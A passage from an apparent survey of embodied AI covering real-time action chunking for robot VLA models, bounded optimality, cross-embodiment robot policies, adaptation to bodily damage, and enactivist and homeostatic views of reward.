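2. The process takes the latest observation and forecasts the coming delay *d*, cautiously using the longest of several recent delays.
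3. It ties the first *d* actions of the new chunk to their old values, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
4. It fills in the remaining actions. At each flow-matching step, it estimates what the finished chunk will be, compares this with the old chunk, and corrects the difference, strongly for the near future and more weakly for later actions.
5. The robot switches to the new chunk when it is ready, skips the actions already carried out, and records the actual delay for the next forecast.

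The technique comes from image editing, where "inpainting" means filling in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. Take a chunk of 16 actions with a delay of 4, when the robot has carried out 5 actions since the last computation began. The first four actions of the new chunk have a weight of 1, so the correction pulls them fully towards the old values. The last five have a weight of 0, because the old chunk did not extend that far. The seven in between have the weight

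W = c · (eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1)

where *c* falls in equal steps from 7/8 to 1/8. The weights therefore decline from 0.71 to 0.01, which leaves the later actions freer to respond to the new observation.

The new chunk depends on the observation and on the actions the robot has already committed to. In effect, real-time chunking gives an existing policy the benefit of state augmentation. But the delay cannot exceed half the length of the chunk, or half a second for π0.5. The corrections also raise the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

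Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. The simulated robots apply forces directly and cannot simply hold a position while they wait. As the delay increased from 0 to 4 steps, real-time chunking maintained its performance best. Averaging overlapping chunks performed badly even with no delay.

In the physical tests, a two-armed robot running π0.5 struck a match and lit a candle, plugged in a network cable, made a bed, folded a shirt, sorted out and folded crumpled laundry, and put dishes in a sink. Black and colleagues added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, which brought the total delay to about 11 and 16 steps, respectively. They ran each combination of task, method and delay 10 times, which took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time.

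Real-time chunking completed as much of the tasks per minute with a total delay above 300 milliseconds as it did without the added delay. The robot that stopped between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. The two averaging methods could not run with added delay because the arms shook enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking was still faster after Black and colleagues subtracted the stop-and-start robot's pauses, which suggests that it also made fewer mistakes. Its advantage in the final score was large for the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt.

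These results show that a robot can move smoothly despite a long delay, but not that it can respond quickly to events, since a shirt or a network cable mostly stays where it is while the model computes. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they tested more dynamic settings, such as walking, only in simulation.

### Newer methods and conflicting test results

Several groups have since proposed alternatives. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMAC, which retrains the policy with random simulated delays and grades it only on the actions the robot would still have time to carry out. REMAC adds no computing time when the robot runs.

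Agouzoul compared real-time chunking with three other methods. The first is a version of real-time chunking that trains the network to continue a partly executed chunk. The second, VLASH, predicts the arm's position when the actions will start. The third, A2C2, adds a small network that uses the newest observation at every control step to correct the large model's next action. On 10 of Black and colleagues' simulated tasks, with a delay of 8 steps, A2C2 succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, while switching chunks without correction succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time. With longer chunks and delays of up to 15 steps, real-time chunking was hardly better than no correction.

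*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an add-on that predicts what the robot's sensors will report when the new actions begin, and gives that prediction to an unchanged VLA. The add-on starts with the old image and the pending actions, works out where the arm will be, and shifts the parts of the image that the arm's movement will affect. Like a POMDP's belief update, it carries the agent's estimate forward through each pending action, but it omits the last step because it has no new observation with which to correct the estimate.

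Both studies tested SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one arm. Their results for a delay of 20 steps differ widely.

| Study | Actions carried out per chunk | No correction | Real-time chunking | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agouzoul | 50 | 10–12% | about 20% | A2C2, about 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 25 | 56% | 59% | FutureRTC, 69% |

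The number of actions per chunk probably explains much of the difference, because a robot that carries out 50 actions goes twice as long without new information. Agouzoul's setting is also unfavourable to real-time chunking. Black and colleagues limit the number of actions carried out to the chunk length minus the delay, so that some old actions remain for the new chunk to match. SmolVLA's chunks contain 50 actions, so carrying out all 50 breaks this limit whenever there is a delay. This does not explain the weak results on the other simulated tasks. VLASH also did well in Agouzoul's LIBERO test, at about 56 per cent, but it used true future positions from recorded demonstrations, which a working robot would not have.

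Jiang and colleagues also measured which kind of old information harms performance most. They gave SmolVLA inputs that were 20 steps old and let the robot carry out each chunk from its first action, as if no time had passed. It succeeded in 0.7 per cent of trials. Correcting only the arm's position raised this to 5.8 per cent, and also predicting the image raised it to 67.5 per cent. The prediction depends on the robot's own planned movements, though. If a person reaches into the workspace during the delay, neither the old image nor the pending actions reflect it.

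Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, study how long a robot takes to respond to such an event. If the event happens just before a computation starts, the response comes after one computing time. If it happens just after, the robot has to wait for the next computation. For a robot that computes while it moves, the average reaction time is

computing time + ½ · (time between the starts of two computations)

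π0.5 ran on a fast graphics processor for a robot that takes 30 commands a second. Each computation took 80 milliseconds, and a new one could start every 100 milliseconds. The average reaction time was therefore 130 milliseconds when the robot kept moving during the computation, compared with 170 milliseconds when it stopped to compute. On a cheaper processor, the averages were 470 and 622 milliseconds. Computing during movement shortens the average reaction time by only half the computing time, which is less than the smoother motion might suggest.

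Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens the reaction time by finishing the first action early. Flow-matching VLAs normally put every action in a chunk through the same number of steps, typically 10, although the next action is easier to predict than one a second away. FASTER computes the first action in a single step and sends it to the robot while the model works on the rest. The time to the first action falls by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, rather than 10, because the model still has to process the images in full. In a table-tennis test, the robot that stopped to compute failed to respond to incoming balls. The robot using FASTER scored highest, and its racket began to turn earlier and met the ball at a better angle.

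### Choosing a program for a particular machine

FASTER plays better table tennis by using less computation on the action it needs first. An ordinary POMDP cannot account for this improvement, because its policies have no running time and a more accurate action is always at least as good as a less accurate one. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposed a standard of rationality that accounts for running time.

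They separate an agent into a program and an architecture. The architecture M is the machine that runs the program and connects it to the environment. At each time step, M produces an action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still computing. Running a program *l* on M therefore defines a rule, written Agent(l, M), that maps histories of observations to actions. Feasible(M) is the set of rules that programs can carry out on M. It is much smaller than the set of computable rules, because a feasible rule has to deliver each action on time.

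Let V be the expected utility of the events that follow when an agent acts in a given range of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the rule

f\* = the rule *f* that maximises V(f, E)

with no restriction on *f*. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

l\* = the program *l* for M that maximises V(l, M, E)

Russell and Subramanian's first example is tournament chess on an ordinary computer. A program that searches every game to its end would find the best move, but its clock would run out first, so the perfectly rational rule lies outside Feasible(M). A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million. At least one of them must therefore have the best expected result under tournament rules, though they do not identify which.

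They do find the best program for simpler problems, such as a machine that reads addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several procedures for reading an address, each with a quality *q* and a running time *t*. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If every second costs a fixed amount *c*, it runs the procedure with the highest value of

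q − c · t

If the deadline is random, it may be best to run several procedures in sequence, starting with a quick one so that some answer is ready. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds. A procedure that takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7 has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. One that takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5 has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

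The formula for a fixed cost shows how the best controller for a robot depends on its computer. Suppose an arm picks parts from a moving belt. A small network would grip 90 per cent of parts if it could answer instantly, but it takes 50 milliseconds. A large one would grip 97 per cent but takes 320 milliseconds. Suppose also that each 100 milliseconds of delay lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points because the part moves on. The small network then grips 88 per cent of parts and the large one about 84. With the same arm, belt and goal but a processor twice as fast, the large network does better, gripping about 91 per cent compared with 89 for the small one.

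Bounded optimality is still a decision-theoretic standard, since it maximises expected utility, but it optimises the whole program instead of each action. Working out the best amount of thinking for each decision would also take time, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by leaving the optimisation to the designer, who chooses a program once, for all the situations it will meet.

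Abel and colleagues objected that a policy doesn't specify how much computation an agent needs or how long that computation takes. Bounded optimality includes both, so running the same network on a local chip and on a distant server makes two agents with different values. The processor and its connections belong to the agent, while the robot's limbs remain part of the environment. For a VLA, including computation and its timing is the most useful extension of the standard model, because the processor, network size and number of flow-matching steps affect whether the robot reaches the ball in time.

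For designers, though, the definition mostly states the goal. Nobody can search all the programs that fit on a modern graphics processor, and Russell and Subramanian's constructions cover only short sequences of fixed procedures. In practice, engineers test a few candidate programs on a particular machine, as Lu and colleagues did with two graphics processors. The definition also assumes a fixed architecture. If a falling crate damages the processor, the agent the theory describes no longer exists, and the theory doesn't explain how the agent should have prevented the damage.

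### Language models and the software around them

A VLA sends commands to the motors directly or through a simple low-level controller. Other robots use a general language model that writes instructions such as "go to the kitchen", which conventional software turns into movement. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, a 2026 essay, examines this kind of division. In it, a Cartesian agent is a learned model joined to engineered software by a narrow interface of text or other symbols. The software controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers, when it tries again and when it stops.

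The name "Cartesian agent" refers to Descartes' separation of mind and body. The Cartesian agent in the Arbital article is separate from its environment, whereas here the division is within the agent's own control system, between the model and the software around it. That software can serve as the model's memory, as Otto's notebook did for him, and can also take over part of action selection.

The essay contrasts this design with the brain, where control works in layers. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture, breathing and walking within fractions of a second. Other circuits choose between competing actions, and the cerebellum corrects errors in predicted movement. The cortex adds flexible predictions that influence the older circuits without replacing them. Each layer has its own internal state and way of learning, and constantly exchanges signals with the others. By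 contrast, engineers first train a language model to predict text and add control afterwards. Any information the model needs about the robot's balance or grip has to reach it through the interface.

Models can differ greatly in how much information they send across the interface. A VLA that controls two arms and two grippers at 50 commands a second produces 700 numbers a second. A language model that writes "pick up the cup" leaves other software to produce all of those numbers. It can't make the grip slightly gentler unless a programmer has provided a way to ask for it.

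The essay describes three design pathways, which differ in where control lies.

| Pathway | Where control lies | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | With people and institutions; the model plans, checks or advises | No independent, long-running action by the model | Bad or persuasive advice; people who rely on it too much |
| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and engineered software | Quick to build from existing models; easy to log and restrict | Sensitivity to details of the software; errors that build up over long tasks |
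| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | Better adjustment to the effects of its own actions | Harder to inspect and restrict; expensive to train |

Cartesian agents are difficult to evaluate because they are sensitive to the surrounding software. A small change in the wording of a prompt or the format of a command can change what the agent does, even if the task is the same. A model may therefore look incapable in one test and become much more capable after a minor repair to the software. This means a safety test of one version may not predict much about how the next will behave.

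Engineers can put limits on a text interface, such as a list of permitted commands, but an integrated agent handles everything inside a network, which offers fewer places to set limits. According to the essay, designers will probably move towards integration anyway because it improves performance, and will lose some external oversight as a result.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* presents VLAs as a step towards integrated agents, but the delay experiments show that the step is only partial. In real-time chunking, ordinary software outside the network forecasts the delay, starts each computation and switches between chunks. The methods that retrain the network move some of this work into it, but protective functions can stay outside in either design. When the averaging methods made the arms shake, the robot's protective stop halted them without any decision by the VLA. Mahmood and colleagues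 similarly ran safety limits in a separate fast process, which could check the arm's position more often than the policy chose actions. A robot with a 300-millisecond delay needs a safety layer like this if people work near it.

The essay's contribution is to treat the interface as something to design and test, while a POMDP takes the sets of actions and observations as given. It does not offer a new formal model of agency. A modeller can draw the boundary of a POMDP at the text interface, which makes the engineered software part of the environment, or at the motors, which makes the software part of the agent. The essay reports no experiments of its own. It does not claim that AI systems have to resemble brains, and it accepts that many features of the brain may be accidents of evolution or consequences of a limited energy supply.

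### A robot that fetches butter

Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, measured how well language models direct a robot when other software handles the detailed movement. The model controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera by giving it simple commands, such as to drive to a point or take a picture. The tasks were parts of an errand to fetch butter for someone, including working out which package contained the butter and noticing that the person had moved.

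The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 per cent. The models had the most trouble with planning a route in several stages and with social understanding, such as waiting for the person to confirm that they had taken the butter. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical situations did no better.

Inference delay probably explains little of this gap, because a vacuum cleaner can stand still while the model computes. The score doesn't separate weaknesses in the models from weaknesses in the commands and software they had to use. Stronger language models have since replaced those in the test, so the 2025 result of 40 per cent is not an estimate of what current models can do.

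## One controller for many bodies, and bodies that change

The language models in Butter-Bench could steer a vacuum cleaner because other software turned their commands into movement, and with different software they could steer another machine. Using a single policy to produce the detailed movements of many different robots is a harder test of whether decision-making can be separated from the body. Several groups have built such policies since 2023, and their results are the strongest evidence for describing an agent apart from its body, as the standard model does.

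### Pooling data from different robots

Roboticists used to train a separate model for each robot, and often for each task. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) instead pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot. They trained two existing types of network on data from nine of these robots and tested them in 3,600 trials on six.

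The smaller network, RT-1-X, has 35 million parameters. In five settings with little data, its average success rate was 50 per cent higher than that of the laboratories' own models (a relative increase, such as from 40 to 60 per cent). Where a robot already had plenty of data, training on other robots' data as well lowered the success rate. On Google's robot, RT-1-X succeeded in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent for the same network trained on that robot alone. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, reached 91 per cent, so the small network probably lacked the capacity to learn to control nine different robots.

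O'Neill and colleagues also tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in data from another robot, a small arm called WidowX. A model trained on the Google robot's own data succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time, while RT-2-X succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. When they removed the WidowX data from RT-2-X's training set, its success rate fell to 42.8 per cent, so much of the gain came from a different body's data.

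Both networks output seven numbers for every robot, which describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Software rescales these numbers for each robot. They represent positions on some robots and speeds on others, and their coordinate axes differ, so the same output can cause very different motions. Each network has to learn what its output does on each robot, presumably by recognising the robot in the camera image. O'Neill and colleagues tested only robots that were in the training data.

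### A thousand simulated walkers

Simulation lets researchers train controllers on far more bodies than any laboratory owns. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) examines whether training on more bodies helps a policy control new ones. The researchers generated 1,012 legged robots (348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six) that differed in limb size, number of knees and range of joint motion. They set aside about a fifth for testing, used reinforcement learning to train a specialist controller for each of the rest, and then trained one network to imitate all the specialists.

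The network's average reward on the test bodies rose from 18 with about 40 training bodies to nearly 30 with all 817. Collecting more data from the 40 bodies soon stopped helping, so the improvement came from the variety of bodies. About 100 bodies of the same type were enough for robots with four or six legs, while humanoids continued to benefit from more.

The final policy also walked on two real robots that it had not trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's rear knees, it settled into a stable limp. The H1 walked less well. Both robots resembled some of the simulated ones, and the study reports rewards instead of success rates, so it doesn't show how often an unfamiliar robot would fall. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained on more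 bodies, using up to 10 million variations of 50 legged robots. They also report transfer to unfamiliar real robots, both humanoid and four-legged.

### New robots and new combinations

*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports a similar result for humanoids alone. One policy controlled 12 robots it had not been trained on, although a separate policy trained for each robot did better.

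Recent tests with arms and grippers are often less demanding, because the training data include the robot, though they show only other robots doing the task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. The company claims that its own model folded a shirt with a pair of UR5e arms that had never folded laundry during training, and that it did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at the task with the same arms. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier than most of those in the training data, and they stand at the sides of the table, so they have to fold the shirt in a different way.

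*Being-H0.5* (2026) makes a similar claim for another robot, but acknowledges low success rates and less reliable precision. It also reports that a specialist version did best in most categories of familiar tasks, with the general version close behind.

The camera image may show which body a policy is controlling, but the inputs can have the same format for different bodies. In *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), two versions of an arm called Piper have identical sensors and the same number of joint readings, although their mechanical structures differ. The developers therefore give the network an explicit description of the arm's links and joints.

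### The body as a hidden variable

Such a description has a natural place in the standard model. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) treats a change of robot as a change of context in a contextual Markov decision process, a family of decision processes that share a structure but differ in some background fact. Let φ stand for the relevant facts about the body, such as the strength of each leg. The transition probabilities become

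T(s′ | s, a, φ)

If the robot knows φ, the policy can take it as an input, as in the study of simulated walkers. If it doesn't, the modeller adds φ to the hidden part of the state, and the result is an ordinary POMDP. The robot can then learn about its body the way it learns about anything else it cannot observe directly.

Suppose a two-legged robot knows that one of its legs is weak but not which one. A push from the strong leg completes a step 90 per cent of the time, and a push from the weak leg 30 per cent. The robot starts with equal probabilities, pushes with its left leg, and fails. A weak leg fails 70 per cent of the time and a strong one 10 per cent, so by Bayes' rule

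P(left leg is weak | failure) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

If the robot pushes with its left leg again, its chance of success is 0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.9, or about 0.38. With its right leg, the chance is about 0.83, so it should switch. If the first step had succeeded, the probability of a weak left leg would have dropped to 0.25, and the robot should have used the left leg again. A robot that follows this rule completes its second step 78 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a robot that learns nothing from the first. The same policy tends to favour the right leg in one body and the left leg in the other.

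Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, apply this idea to a real Go2. They trained a walking policy in simulation with the true body parameters as an input, then trained a second network to estimate those parameters from the last 20 control steps (0.4 seconds). In the tests on the real robot, they limited the motion of the front right leg or loaded batteries onto the robot's back. For comparison, they ran the same walking policy with the body parameters set to those of a normal Go2. They ran 10 trials in each condition.

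| Change to the body | Success with estimation | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 80% | 20% |
| Leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 30% | 0% |
| Load of 2.5 kg | 70% | 30% |
| Load of 5 kg | 50% | 0% |

Estimating the body helped in every condition. When it worked, the robot used the restricted leg as a crutch, or lowered its trunk and kept its feet on the ground for longer to carry the load. The paper's abstract says that the robot walks stably with a fully locked leg or a 5-kilogram load, but half of the trials with that load, which is about a third of the robot's weight, failed. In simulation, the policy performed nearly as well as one that received the true parameters. Li and colleagues did not run that comparison on the real robot, so the failures could be due to wrong estimates or to the limits of the walking policy.

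The second network outputs a single estimate, while a POMDP's belief gives a probability for every possible body. Training by squared error pushes the estimate towards the average of the possibilities. When the evidence leaves open whether a robot is carrying nothing or 5 kilograms, the estimate will therefore be about the same as when the evidence clearly shows 2.5 kilograms. A belief would distinguish these cases, and in the uncertain one it could justify a careful test step before the robot walks on.

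### Designing the body and the controller together

All these policies adapt to bodies that somebody else designed. When a designer can change both the body and the controller, the best choice of each depends on the other. Suppose a small robot can have springy or stiff legs and use a bouncing or careful gait, and that it covers the following distances in metres per minute.

| | Bouncing gait | Careful gait |
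|---|---|---|
| **Springy legs** | 10 | 4 |
| **Stiff legs** | 3 | 7 |

A designer who starts with stiff legs and a careful gait gets 7. Changing only the legs reduces this to 4, changing only the gait reduces it to 3, and changing both raises it to 10. Optimising the controller for the stiff legs, and then the legs for that controller, would therefore never find the best combination.

*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, a 2021 paper by Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford University, studied this kind of dependence by using an evolutionary algorithm to vary the bodies of simulated creatures made of jointed limbs. Each new creature inherited a modified body but had to learn to move from scratch by reinforcement learning. The algorithm selected creatures by how well they performed after training, not by how quickly they learned. Later generations still learned faster than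 their ancestors, because their bodies were more stable and used less energy. Creatures whose bodies had evolved in a harder environment, where the task was to push a box over uneven ground, were also better at learning new tasks.

The MIT walking robot's designers did not make this comparison. Every creature used the same learning method, so the later generations' faster learning came from their bodies. Selection did somewhat favor fast learning, though, since a creature with a limited training period gets further if it learns quickly. The results also come from a simulator, where a new body costs nothing to build.

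Another method, Transform2Act, which Ye Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses reinforcement learning to design the body as well as control it. Each run starts with a simple body, and the policy's first actions add or remove limbs. Its next actions set properties such as limb length and motor strength. The policy then controls the finished body, and only this last stage earns a reward. Since the earlier actions affect that reward, the learning algorithm improves them along with the movements. In simulated locomotion tasks, Transform2Act found better designs than the evolutionary methods Yuan and colleagues tested it against.

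Transform2Act shows that joint design does not require a new formalism. The current body is part of the state, and changing it is an action. The policy π still contains all the adjustable parameters, and now includes a rule for choosing the mechanics. But the agent that makes these choices is a design program. A real robot starts work after the design is finished, and usually cannot lengthen a leg even if a longer one would work better.

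### Damage and growth

Real bodies change in use. In the two-leg example, φ stays fixed, but a modeller can give it transition probabilities. Suppose the robot's motors overheat in turn, so before each step there is a 10 per cent chance that the weak leg recovers and the other becomes weak. The probability of 0.875 after the first failure then falls to 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 before the second step. The robot has to keep checking which leg is weak, because older evidence is less informative about its present body.

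A robot can also recover from damage without working out what has broken. Antoine Cully and colleagues demonstrated this with a six-legged robot in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015). Before deploying the robot, they used a simulation of it undamaged to collect about 13,000 gaits and predict how well each would work. After damage, the robot tried the most promising gait, measured the result, and revised its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait it had tried worked nearly as well as the best revised prediction. The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, in less than two minutes.

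Cully and colleagues' robot never estimated φ. In the two-leg example, it would learn that pushing with the right leg works better, but it would form no belief about the left leg. Li and colleagues' method is much faster, but they tested it only on restricted joints and extra weight, the kinds of change it was trained on. Cully and colleagues' 2015 method needs no list of possible injuries, but at least one of its stored gaits must still work.

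Some robots can gain parts as well as lose them. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder and colleagues describe robotic bars that can lengthen, shorten and join end to end with magnets. The bars assembled into flat shapes and then into a three-dimensional tetrahedron. When a tetrahedron picked up another bar and used it as a walking stick, it moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Unlike Bohr's stick, the extra bar has its own motors. The experiments concern the mechanics of growth and repair, and do not show that a policy can learn to use parts it has never had.

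Fellous and colleagues require an embodied system to have an identity that persists through time. In the standard model, a robot's policy and memory together can provide that identity when the robot exchanges its parts, as long as the policy can still send commands to the new body.

### When the interface changes

The variable φ changes what actions do, but not the sets of actions and observations. Li and colleagues' robot had 12 motors before and after each change. If a robot attaches a part with a thirteenth motor, a policy with 12 outputs cannot command it. The robot's beliefs can't adapt either, because its observation probabilities cover only the sensors it started with. Losing a motor is easier to represent, because the command still exists but no longer has an effect.

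One repair is to start with a larger fixed interface. According to *Cloak* (2026), some VLAs, including π0, use action vectors with spare entries so that robots with different numbers of motors can share a format. Suppose a policy has entries for 20 motors and the robot starts with 12. The other eight commands do nothing until somebody attaches a part, and then one of them moves it. Attaching a part is then an ordinary change in φ, so the standard model can represent any growth that the designer anticipated.

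A place in the vector for the thirteenth command is of limited use if that command never moved anything during training, because the network has had no chance to learn what it does. *Cloak* notes that most cross-robot methods still need new data or another learned module for a new robot. Its method hides the gripper from the VLA's camera image so that an unfamiliar gripper doesn't confuse the model. HoloBrain takes the opposite approach and gives the network more information about the body.

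The simulated walkers use a more flexible repair, a network design called URMA that processes each joint separately. For every joint *j*, the network receives a reading *r* and a description *d*, which includes the joint's position and its limits. In simplified form, it first combines all the joints into a summary of fixed length:

z = Σ w(dⱼ) · f(rⱼ)

It then produces a command for each joint from that joint's description and reading, the summary, and readings that concern the whole body, written r₀:

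aⱼ = g( dⱼ, rⱼ, h(z, r₀) )

The functions *w*, *f*, *g* and *h* are the same for every robot, and the first three are also the same for every joint. A thirteenth joint adds one term to the sum and one more use of *g*, so the network doesn't need a spare place for it. The network does need a description of the new joint, which must resemble the joints it has trained on. A network trained on only one type of robot, such as humanoids, and tested on all three types earned between a fifth and half as much reward as one trained on all three. Neither repair would handle a completely new kind of part, such as a suction cup, and someone would have to redefine the action and observation sets.

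Even with a shared interface, the same command can have different physical effects on different robots. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move the gripper slightly forward, which may press harder on an object with one robot than with another. The paper uses "embodiment gap" to mean the work still needed before a shared model can run on a particular robot. This work includes matching the model's output to the robot's controller, maintaining stable contact with objects, and recovering from failures. OpenVLA, for instance, needs 10 to 150 demonstrations on a new robot.

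Success rates tend not to reflect this work. Domae and colleagues classified 21 groups of methods by the main work remaining in each, and placed none in the category for safety and recovery. They concluded that safe stopping and recovery are not yet central topics in this research. They also checked public reports on nine groups of methods. For seven, they could not find how often people had stopped the robot or helped it recover, so a reader can't tell how much of a high success rate is due to the policy.

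When an engineer moves a policy to a new robot, a rule for stopping safely may not transfer along with the skill, for instance from a bolted-down arm to a humanoid that has to balance. The engineer has to test separately whether the new robot can stop and recover safely.

### What transfer shows

Shared policies are good evidence against the view that a controller can work only in the body it developed for. The Go2 walked with a policy that had never controlled a Go2, and a much larger robot learned new skills from a WidowX arm's data. Engineers also have a practical reason to keep the standard boundary, since they can reuse a policy, and much of its training, when they replace the hardware.

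The results are much weaker evidence about how important the body is. In the hopping example, a single policy could follow the rule "bounce on springy legs and step carefully on stiff ones". It would choose the best gait for each robot, but the first would still travel 10 metres a minute and the second 7, entirely because of their legs. Even when a policy takes φ as an input, good control depends on the body, because the policy has learned that dependence.

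Transfer and morphological computation are different properties, and a system can have a great deal of both. Unpowered walkers are the extreme case, because the policy "do nothing" transfers perfectly between them and contributes nothing to the walk.

Specialist policies still do better than shared ones on individual humanoids. This could mean that each body needs something a shared policy cannot provide, or that the shared network is too small or has trained too little. O'Neill and colleagues' results on Google's robot support the second explanation in at least one case, because the gap almost disappeared with the larger network.

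To find out how much a body contributes, researchers have to change the body while keeping the learning method the same, as Gupta and colleagues did. Developers of shared policies could make a similar comparison with data they already have by reporting a policy's performance on each body alongside the average. Large differences would show engineers where a better leg or gripper might help more than further training.

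## Agents that must keep their own bodies working

After Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot lost a leg, it searched for a new gait because its designers had scored it on how well it walked. If they had scored it on lying still, losing the leg would hardly have mattered. An injured animal also has to find a new way to move, but nobody scores how well it does, and it may starve if it fails.

Enactivists base an objection on this difference. Enactivism is the view that cognition consists in the activity of a living or self-maintaining body in its environment. In the standard model, the reward comes from outside the agent. Enactivists hold that a living agent's goals arise from its need to maintain itself, and that a model with an external reward leaves this out.

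### Goals of the agent's own

Froese and Ziemke argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) that a thermostat's goal of a warm room belongs to its designer, even if an observer can attribute it to the thermostat. They think that building a motivation into the controller doesn't change this. One of their examples is a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wants a drink is at best a metaphor.

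They trace the difference between robots and organisms to what each has to do to exist. A robot that is switched off is still the same robot, but an organism whose metabolism stops is no longer an organism. The simplest case is a living cell. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane around it, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart, so the reactions can continue. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis. Poison is bad for a cell even without a scoring rule, because it stops the process that keeps the cell in existence.

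Self-production alone gives only a crude standard, by which everything short of destruction is equally good. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) therefore added a second condition, adaptivity. (Di Paolo later co-wrote the definition from which Abel and colleagues took their four conditions of agency.) A system is viable while its essential variables stay within the limits that keep it working. An adaptive system detects whether it is drifting towards one of these limits and acts to reverse the drift. Suppose an animal can survive body temperatures from 35 to 41 degrees. When its temperature is 40 and rising, an adaptive animal looks for shade, while one without adaptivity carries on as before until it dies. The adaptive animal responds differently when its temperature is 40 and falling. Viability limits resemble Virgo and colleagues' good set, except that the body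 determines them instead of an observer.

Froese and Ziemke turn the two conditions into design principles. Engineers can already satisfy a weak version of the second, because they can choose the limits themselves. For example, a robot might have to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on the left half. It would then fail whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes no difference to the robot.

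The first principle, that the system must generate its own identity, is much more demanding, and Froese and Ziemke call it the "hard problem of enactive AI". It rules out building the agent directly. It also rules out evolving one with an algorithm, as Beer did, because a person still has to specify roughly what the candidates are. The designer could only arrange an environment in which an agent forms by itself.

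Froese and Ziemke concede that a precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective, and ask readers to judge the proposed link by how coherent a theory it allows. *Living systems* objects to this link, granting that organisms have a special two-way relationship with their environments but denying that the dynamics of this relationship justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. Beer's coupled equations, for example, contain no term for a goal.

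Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, apply the objection to current methods. Sutton co-wrote the textbook that puts the reward outside the agent. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it has its own standard for doing so. A program that learns from labelled examples does not evaluate its behaviour or have its own standard. A control system can measure how far it is from a target, and a reinforcement learner can also judge whether a whole course of action turned out well, but somebody else supplies the standard for both. Programs that reward themselves for learning something new go a little further. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no existing method achieves autonomy in the full enactive sense. They leave open what an artificial agent would have to maintain, and mention its battery, hardware and learned skills as candidates.

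### Reward as a return to the set point

Decision theorists can reply by building the body's needs into the reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe an animal's internal condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. The animal's drive, D, is its distance from the ideal condition, called the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungry animal than to one that has nearly eaten enough.

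For a body temperature *h* with a set point of 37 degrees and squared distance, the drive and reward are

D(h) = (h − 37)²

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

An animal at 39 degrees has a drive of 4. If it cools to 38, its drive falls to 1 and it receives a reward of 3. Cooling again to 37 brings a reward of 1, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 0.9. The table compares this path with two others that end at the same temperature.

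| Temperatures | Rewards | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39, 38, 37 | 3, then 1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 39, 39, 37 | 0, then 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 39, 43, 37 | −32, then 36 | 0.4 | 4 |

When future rewards are discounted, the animal does best by cooling down at once. Without discounting, all three paths give the same total reward, including one through 43 degrees, which would probably kill a person. The reward lost by moving away from the set point exactly equals the reward gained by returning later, so the total depends only on the first and last temperatures.

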